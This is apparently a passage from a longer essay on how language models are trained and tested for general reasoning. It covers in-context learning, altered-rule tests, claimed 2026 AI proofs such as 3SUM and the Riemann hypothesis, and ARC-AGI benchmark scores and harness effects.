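Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris", and after "is" the model gives Paris a probability of 0.2 and Lyon 0.3. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The model computes the probabilities from a score for each token. To reduce the error, the training program should raise the score for Paris in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lower the score for Lyon in proportion to 0.3. It works backwards through the network to find how much each weight affected the scores, then changes every weight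 slightly. If Paris now gets a probability of 0.25, the error has fallen to about 1.39. The program repeats this for hundreds of billions of tokens or more.

At that point the model can only continue text, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also have it attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and coding, and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This loosely resembles how Turing wanted to train his child machine, with reward and punishment signals.

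People in the field often say that they grow these models rather than program them, because nobody writes rules for French grammar or for proving theorems, and nobody can read the finished weights like a list of instructions. But in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one very small network had learned. They had trained it to add two whole numbers below 113 and to subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, much as a clock subtracts 12. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and eventually got almost all the others right. Nobody had programmed trigonometry into it, but it was converting each number into an angle and combining the angles with trigonometric formulas such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

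A trained model is still a program, so every step it takes still follows from its instructions, even though it usually picks at random among the likelier tokens. But its programmers cannot foresee the results, and they know even less about how it will behave than Samuel did about his checkers program, because he at least wrote its list of features.

The claim that a system is competent only where its makers prepared it is harder to judge. It is false if preparing a system means writing rules for a task, or even having the task in mind, but it may still be true if training on data counts as preparation. Its defenders can then explain away any success by supposing that the data contained something similar, so the claim can only be tested by giving models problems that the data are unlikely to contain.

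### Learning from the prompt

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They found that it could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is the text a user gives it. Suppose the prompt is:

> p.l/a!n-e t = planet
>
> w!i.n/t e-r = winter
>
> g-a/r d.e!n =

The obvious continuation is "garden", although the prompt doesn't state the rule, which is to remove the extra characters. The model's weights stay fixed while it processes the prompt, so whatever it picks up from the examples exists only in the numbers it calculates on the way to an answer, and none of it is kept afterwards. On puzzles of this kind, GPT-3 was right about 8 per cent of the time with no examples, 45 per cent with one, and 67 per cent with many. But it could hardly ever restore a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

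Training on prediction can produce this ability because text is full of lists and tables, and a model that picks up the pattern of a list predicts the next item better. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic identified one mechanism, which they called an induction head. This part of the network finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned an invented town called Port Averell, the next "Port" makes "Averell" likely, even though the name was never in the training data. Olsson and colleagues suggested that similar parts, which match tokens by their role instead of their exact form, account for much of what models learn from a prompt.

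GPT-3's arithmetic falls somewhere between looking up sums in a table and applying the school rule for addition. It correctly answered all the two-digit additions in the test, about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones and 9 per cent of the five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit sums from the test and found fewer than 1 per cent of them, so GPT-3 was not just looking up stored answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1.

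Examples in a prompt might teach a model a new task, or they might only indicate which of its existing abilities to use. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They gave models examples with random labels, such as film reviews marked favourable or unfavourable by chance, and the models classified new items almost as well as with correct labels. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google swapped the labels consistently, so that every favourable review in the prompt was marked unfavourable. Small models mostly ignored the swap, while large ones mostly followed it. Nothing in ordinary text would lead a model to call a good review bad, so the large models must have been getting the rule from the prompt, though it was a very simple rule to learn.

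### Changing the rules

A more demanding test keeps a familiar task and changes one of its rules. Addition in base nine, for example, follows the procedure taught in school, except that a column overflows at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62, one adds 7 and 2 to get nine, writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the answer is 100.

Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on such sums and ten other altered tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One task swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much worse in base nine, though still far better than guessing. Models also tended to do better with alternatives that appear more often in text, such as base eight, which programmers sometimes use. The models seem to have combined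 recall with a more general method. People are slower in base nine too, but someone who understood carrying would get most of the sums right with enough time and paper.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turned 100 school word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and their scores varied from one set of versions to another. But the strongest models' scores hardly changed. GPT-4o still got about 95 per cent right, so the test gave little evidence that it had memorised the original problems.

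Irrelevant details reduced scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details lowered the score of o1-preview, a more advanced model, by about 17 percentage points, and weaker models lost far more. Part of the drop may come from the conventions of word problems, since a schoolchild might also suspect that a teacher had mentioned the small kiwis for a reason. Even so, people who know what a kiwi is should see that the small ones still count toward the total.

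*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) describes the same pattern in tests of whether models can work out what other people believe. GPT-4 matched or beat people on most tasks in one standard set, but another group found that models did much worse when researchers reworded such tasks to expose weaknesses. Bakshi concludes that this evidence neither establishes the ability nor rules it out, which seems right for the models tested.

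### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, reported the most widely discussed test of this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They gave four puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The puzzles included the Tower of Hanoi and a version of the river crossing, both of which the General Problem Solver had solved in the 1960s. The researchers could make a puzzle harder by adding disks or travellers without changing its rules.

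On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both kinds collapsed on the hardest puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, it fell to zero by about ten disks. Near that point, the models also began to write out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of space left. Putting a correct procedure in the prompt barely helped. The models could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after a few in the river crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that longer river crossings might be rare in the training data.

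Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a short paper that named Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the researchers had asked for a complete list of moves, and that fifteen disks need 32,767 of them, more than a model could fit into its answer. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models produced a correct one. The river crossing is also impossible with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving it.

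Longer lists of moves also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right with a probability of 0.999. It will complete five disks, which take 31 moves, about 97 per cent of the time. It will complete ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, about 36 per cent of the time, and fifteen disks practically never. So accuracy can collapse as disks are added, even if the model knows the method equally well throughout.

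These replies do not fully explain the result, because models were already failing at eight disks, which need only 255 moves and fit easily in an answer. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2025, asking for a few moves at a time, and models still had trouble at around eight disks. When the researchers used only solvable versions of the river crossing, though, models solved it with more than a hundred pairs. That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small model solve a tower of twenty disks, which took more than a million moves, without errors. They asked for one move at a time and took a vote among several answers. People had supplied the strategy and divided the work into steps, so the experiment shows that the model could carry out a method reliably, not that it could discover one.

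Together, these tests suggest that the models of 2023 to 2025 had learned methods more general than a table of answers, but applied them unreliably when the wording, rules or length of a problem differed from what was common in their training. Developers have since replaced all of those models. The best evidence from 2026 comes from problems whose answers could not have been in the training data because nobody knew them.

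### Two hypotheses about speed

The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Trying every set of three works but is slow. A faster method sorts the list, for example into −8, −3, 1, 2, 6 and 7, and starts with −8, so the other two numbers must add up to 8. It first tries the smallest and largest of the rest, −3 and 7. They add up to only 4, so it replaces −3 with the next number, 1, and 1 + 7 = 8. Each starting number needs at most one pass through the list, so *n* numbers take about *n*² steps. A related problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, and the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps for *n* points.

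For decades nobody could lower either exponent, and computer scientists came to assume that nobody ever would. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a draft from two years earlier in which the author says people held the 3SUM hypothesis because many had tried and failed to disprove it, and because he believed it himself.

Both hypotheses were false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lower the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995, and credit Claude with discovering the algorithm. The savings have no practical use. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent would save about 1 per cent of the running time, and overheads would add far more than that. But many other results in the field depended on the two hypotheses.

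Earlier researchers had shown how to turn each problem into one about triangles in a network, and then into one about multiplying two tables of numbers. One table has *N* rows and *D* columns, the other has *D* rows and *N* columns, and *D* is much smaller than *N*. Their product has *N*² entries, but only about one in √*D* of them is needed. Computing the needed entries one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, because each requires *D* multiplications. The best known method for computing the whole product takes slightly more than *N*² steps, but most of those steps go to entries that aren't needed.

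Claude's algorithm takes Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for computing the whole product and leaves out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries, which reduces the total to about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps. With *D* = 100, and ignoring constant factors, the three methods take about 10*N*², *N*² and 0.75*N*² steps. This bound applies only if *N* is at least *D*¹⁸, which for *D* = 100 means tables with at least 10³⁶ rows. Leaving out operations like this would save very little in most methods of multiplying tables. It works here because Coppersmith's method uses an unusual algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage had found.

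The selective version of Coppersmith's method was new, but nearly everything else had already been published. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified the proof, removed its dependence on random choices, and extended it to further problems. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step.

### A test with and without the hint

Vassilevska Williams had come very close to this result. For years she had told her students that leaving out the unwanted operations ought to work, but her attempts with better-known identities had failed. Her student Shyan Akmal wrote up some further failed attempts in 2023, and nobody worked on the notes after that. Claude's proof used the same approach with a different identity.

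After the discovery she tested how much the approach had helped. She gave Akmal's notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper stating some related conjectures to two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, without internet access. Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. With one more prompt, each produced the algorithm that leads to the results on 3SUM and shortest paths. She then repeated the first step without Akmal's notes but still with Coppersmith's paper. Neither model succeeded in three tries, and in one of them Fable 5.1 responded that a refutation along that route probably didn't exist.

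The comparison is tiny, with one run each in the first condition and three in the second, but it is one of the few from 2026 that separate a model's own ability from the help people gave it. Like most people in Gick and Holyoak's tumour experiment, the public models could carry out the idea once given it but could not find it themselves. Anthropic's internal model, which produced the original proof, presumably found the idea without the notes, since nobody had published them.

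Walid Saba had argued that this could not happen. In BLOG@CACM's *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, written when GPT-4 was current, he claimed that nobody could ever automate the discovery of exact solutions to novel problems. He reasoned that an AI that devised an algorithm would have to test it, that the test might never finish, and that Turing had proved that no program can tell in every case whether another will finish. But the AI doesn't need a test that works in every case, because an algorithm can come with a proof that it always stops within a stated number of steps, as this one did, and a computer can check that proof. If Saba's argument worked, it would also rule out human programmers finding such solutions, since they cannot solve the halting problem either.

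### Waves and needles

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves can come together at a point and become very intense, like light through a lens. Roughly, the conjecture is that the most intense focusing can last only a short time, so the waves at a typical moment are much less intense than at the worst moment. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle through every direction.

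Mathematicians had been making progress one dimension at a time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models proved local smoothing in every dimension. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary equation, and OpenAI had a Lean version the day after it got the proof.

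The earlier theorems and a large literature on waves were available as training data, but a proof for all dimensions and, apparently, the equation it depends on were not. People chose the conjecture, or at least had made it famous enough to be an obvious choice. It is less clear how much else they contributed to this proof than to many of OpenAI's others. The company had released more than 370 results on 6 October, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that most of them came from a single prompt.

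That is strong evidence against the idea that a person has to steer the model through each problem. But the models can still depend on earlier human work. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, observed that the model had used some highly non-trivial human mathematics, but he thought that no human should get credit for the solution. Mathematicians build on earlier work in the same way, and the people who did that work don't get credit for proving the later theorem.

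### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how wrong the estimate can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of where the zeta function, an infinite sum connected with the primes, equals zero.

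In August 2026 the software engineer Jarred Sumner asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude did not prove it but found a new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of the request. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument, and credits Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof in November with Claude. He had been preparing for the problem since he was a student. Mathematicians proved a parallel hypothesis for objects called function fields long ago. One proof of it, by Sergei Stepanov, relies on multiplicity, the number of times an equation repeats the same solution, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Alpöge describes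 combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steering the work towards the real problem. He and Claude imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, a construction that number theorists already used. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of length √*X*, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. Alpöge says Claude was far ahead of him from that stage on.

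The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves that statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. Mowshowitz notes that a week earlier the forecasting site Metaculus had put the date at 2035, and in July its forecast had been in the 2040s.

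The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, makes fun of a 2021 phrase for systems that stitch together pieces of text without understanding them. The joke is a fair reply to the claim that these systems only recall text, because nobody can recite a proof that doesn't exist yet. Whatever Lovelace meant by originating, this is at least a case of anticipating a mathematical truth. The joke is a weaker reply to the claim that they only recombine text, because most of the pieces already existed. One number theorist in Torres's digest thought the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

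Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the news amazing but denied that it showed AGI had arrived, since an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. He also thought that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The August attempt, in which Claude had much less expert guidance and did not find a proof, gives this view some support. Quanta Magazine likewise reports that the Riemann result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person involved. The most famous result of the year is therefore one of the weaker tests of whether a model can solve problems by itself. The October results, which came from single prompts, are stronger tests, though few people outside mathematics have heard of them.

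These results refute the claim that a program can be no more able than the people who made it or whose work it learned from. Samuel's program had only outplayed its author, whereas the new programs have done better than anyone on problems that the best specialists had worked on for decades. None of these cases involved transfer to a field the developers had not prepared the model for, because developers train their models intensively on mathematics and coding.

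### Work without a checker

A computer could check the answers to all these problems. Such checks give the model a signal to learn from during training, and they let it discard failed attempts and try again when searching for a proof. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Much practical work has no test of that kind.

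The results that OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, says the accompanying paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles did not apply, and many of its references were irrelevant. But she also found a bizarre, completely new kind of code in it. Within mathematics itself, then, the system came up with something no specialist had thought of but failed to explain it to other mathematicians, a task that a competent graduate student can do.

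Alpöge had similar trouble. A written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and its first theorem started with the observation that a number not equal to ½ must be more or less than ½. He released the Lean code instead, with an outline that made little sense to experts. One of them told Quanta Magazine that the formal proof was the only reason to take it seriously.

Paid work for clients is harder to check by machine than a proof. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed, such as animated videos, architectural drawings and small games. Reviewers compared the AI agents' work with the freelancers' and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Some agents handed in files that would not open or videos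 that stopped early, and in some drawings the same house looked different from one view to the next. Agents have improved a great deal since then, particularly at software, so that figure does not show what they could do at the end of 2026.

An agent that submits a broken file has usually failed to open it and check it, as a freelancer would before sending off a job, rather than run into a hard problem. MYCIN lacked the knowledge it needed to handle the cholera patient, but a language model can't be short of knowledge about checking work, because its training data includes many accounts of people doing it. The model also has to apply that knowledge without being prompted, which is a separate ability from having it.

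## Tests built from unfamiliar puzzles and games, 2019 to 2026

Another way to test a model is to give it problems where its wide knowledge should be of little use. In 2019, François Chollet published a set of such puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, along with his measure of intelligence. He and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has added two harder tests and runs a yearly contest.

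### Grids with a hidden rule

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a new grid. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to the new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. People take about 30 seconds on average. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

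Here is a very small puzzle of this kind. Each digit stands for a colour, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 5 0 0 / 5 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 4 / 0 7 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

Each coloured cell spreads its colour only downwards. Example 1 would also fit a rule that fills the whole column, but in example 2 the cell above the 5 stays empty. The answer is therefore 0 0 4 / 0 7 4 / 0 7 4.

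### Writing programs and testing them

A computer can try to solve such puzzles by searching for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. A person writes a library of operations, such as reflecting a grid or moving an object, and the computer tries combinations of them. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 programs of two steps, a million of three and ten billion of five, so the search soon becomes too slow as programs get longer. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, used this method and solved about 20 per cent of a private set of puzzles.

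A language model can propose programs that are more likely to work than those produced by blind enumeration. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) describes how Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write many Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. In Newell and Simon's terms, the model is the generator and the examples are the test.

As the same paper points out, a program can pass every example and still fail on the test grid. A program that finds the first coloured cell and extends it downwards passes both examples above, because each has only one coloured cell, but in the test grid it would extend the 4 and leave the 7 alone. The solver therefore needs some preference among the programs that fit the examples, as the learner of addition did.

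Scaling up language models was not enough by itself to produce high scores on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed at about 34 per cent. It rose to 55.5 per cent in the 2024 contest, where the breakthrough was test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using a puzzle's own examples before the network answers.

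The foundation keeps two sets of puzzles unpublished. It uses the semi-private set to test companies' models. These run on the companies' computers, so the puzzles could leak. The private set is for contest entries, which run without internet access. On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent when it used about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public puzzles.

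### A harder set

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules have several interacting parts. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, ten times as long as on the earlier test. ARC Prize (2025) said that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that April scored about 3 per cent.

NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest with 24.03 per cent on the private set, at an estimated 20 cents per puzzle according to ARC Prize. The team generated many practice puzzles and combined them with test-time training. Commercial models, which could use far more computing, scored higher. That December, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent for $2.20 per puzzle, and a system by the company Poetiq at 54 per cent for $30.

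Poetiq's system has a language model write a program for the puzzle, runs the program, and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent attempts. In The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization*, an observer objects that this approach may not carry over to practical work. Poetiq replied that its solver was specialised but that the larger system behind it was meant for general use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the contest, calls such loops of trial and correction the defining theme of the year.

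Another system kept a library of useful programs so that work on one puzzle could help with the next. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) credits it to Pang and reports scores on the semi-private sets of 77.1 per cent for ARC-AGI-1 and 26.0 per cent for ARC-AGI-2. This is transfer in the ordinary sense, though only between puzzles of one kind.

By the end of 2026 the second test was nearly exhausted as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the test's private set and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Several agents wrote and tested programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system used an openly available language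 model, compressed to fit on four graphics processors, and had twelve hours to run. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

### Solvers that have never read anything

Those entries started with a trained language model, which contains a great deal of prior knowledge. Other people have tried to find out how much a system can do without that knowledge.

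AlexNot contains no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They built AlexNot to search for the program that best compresses the examples, weighing the program's length against its errors. For the small puzzle above, a program that does nothing would be very short but would get three cells wrong, two in example 1 and one in example 2. A slightly longer program that extends every colour downwards gets every cell right. AlexNot repeatedly varies its best programs, guided partly by hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas.

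AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-placed team in the 2025 contest had scored 12.6 per cent, but on the private set, so the comparison is rough. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's system, the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, more than either system alone. They also adapted AlexNot to rediscover equations in physics and biology from noisy measurements, so, as with EMYCIN, the method moved to a new field after people had done preparatory work.

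Small networks trained from scratch have had similar success. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes one that Vakde trained in an hour and a half on a single graphics processor. Its training data included only about a thousand puzzles, among them the test puzzles with their examples but without their answers. It scored 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 set and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In 2025 a paper on a network with 7 million weights won the contest's top prize for a paper. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026.

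These results suggest that solving the puzzles does not require training on a large part of the internet. They also make a high score weaker evidence of general intelligence, because none of these systems could repair a pump, play chess or read a sentence. A narrow system can do fairly well on a test of general intelligence if its makers know in advance what kind of test it will be.

### Games without instructions

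The foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win, and has to work this out by playing. CadiaPlayer, the program that won the General Game Playing competition, by contrast received complete rules for each game.

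The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the test. As a practical check, they considered two games too similar if a program that could play both was no more than half as long as two separate programs. They required that random moves complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the easy opening levels.

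There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The unpublished games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Because the foundation chose the games partly on whether people could solve them, its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of them doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all.

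A model gets credit for each level it completes, according to how many actions it took:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions scores 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Beating the human figure earns a small bonus, but this can't make up for unfinished levels. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has six levels, weighted from 1 to 6. A model matches the human figure on the first two, takes twice as many actions on the third, and gets no further. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 21, or about 18 per cent.

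At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of 0.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 0.4. *ARC-AGI-3* concluded that models could reason well only in fields that their training covered and in which a computer could check the answers.

The low scores on the official test probably reflected difficulty with large grids as well as with unfamiliar rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment that imitated five of the public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had done very poorly on the official test, needed an average of 29 steps per level in these versions, compared with 47 for people. However, five games are a small sample, and text could not fully reproduce the puzzles that are inherently spatial.

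### Scores and harnesses

Scores then rose very fast. They also depended on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The foundation's standard harness is minimal and the same for every model.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
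| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | OpenAI's | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |

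OpenAI looked into the harness because it was puzzled by Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two changes it made, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), explains the problems with the standard harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past actions and a few short notes, but not the plan behind its moves. After 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest messages. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled, and it produced only a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which it had previously not got past the first.

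Astra's results, which came out about five weeks after OpenAI's post, set off an argument about what the scores measured. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness for OpenAI's models that likewise keeps reasoning and condenses long histories. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $19,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. Constantin also objects that people had been comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7.

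Constantin is right about the comparison, but the headline goes too far. Sol had the same two changes in July and reached only 38.3 per cent, on the easier public games. Most of the difference between that and 99.9 per cent must come from the model. Neither change gives the model any information about games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, but nobody would attribute the score of a person with a normal memory to memory alone. OpenAI's harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people. The standard harness is useful for comparing models from different companies, since each gets the same help.

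Some harnesses contain advice about particular games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried these on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game Opus scored 0 with and without it. The foundation concluded that a harness built with some games in mind may not help with others.

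Scores on the public games are weaker evidence for the same reason, because anyone can study those games beforehand. To show this, the foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on all of them by replaying moves recorded from people. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30 to 100 per cent. This result is interesting because NVIDIA had built AVO to speed up code for graphics processors and changed only its tools and how it was scored. But NVIDIA's engineers made those changes for games they could see.

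### How an agent works out a game

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness called Schema that has a model write the rules of each game as a program. The model must first decide what the coloured cells represent, such as which ones form an object. It then guesses how each action changes those objects and tests the guess against everything it has seen so far.

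Suppose the model presses the up key and a blue square moves up one cell. The model writes this as a rule in a program that simulates the game. Later, a grey cell above the square stops it from moving. The rule predicted a move, so the model adds a condition that grey cells block the square. Once the program reproduces every move so far, the model can use it to test plans. If a plan works in the program but not in the game, the model has found another mistake in its rules.

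Schema scored about 99 per cent on the public games with two Claude models and 95 per cent with Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because, when Schema scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result.

Other agents keep their knowledge in different forms. Frieder's stores confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which it can consult after the earlier conversation is gone. It scored 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard. PRO-LONG, also from Duke, lets an agent write code to search its complete record of a game, according to ARC Prize. Tufa Labs, which won the contest with 72.56 per cent, had earlier entered an agent that ran on a fairly small open model. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools hurt the agent's performance and that the gains came from better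 models and from letting them see images.

Astra did much of this without a harness that prompted it to. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

People had to describe each new puzzle for the General Problem Solver, and in 1975 Newell and Simon still considered it an open question how a system could do this for itself. Astra described nearly every game for itself, starting from a grid of colours and a list of keys. It is the clearest case so far of a program doing this preparatory work, which people used to do.

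The score doesn't include the cost of computation. It counts only actions in the game, so a model can test any number of plans internally, or in a program it has written, without lowering its score. Astra's best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players about $20 per game, including a $5 bonus for each game they solved. Chollet's measure also leaves out the cost of computation, and in this case the omission makes the machine look better.

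### Practice

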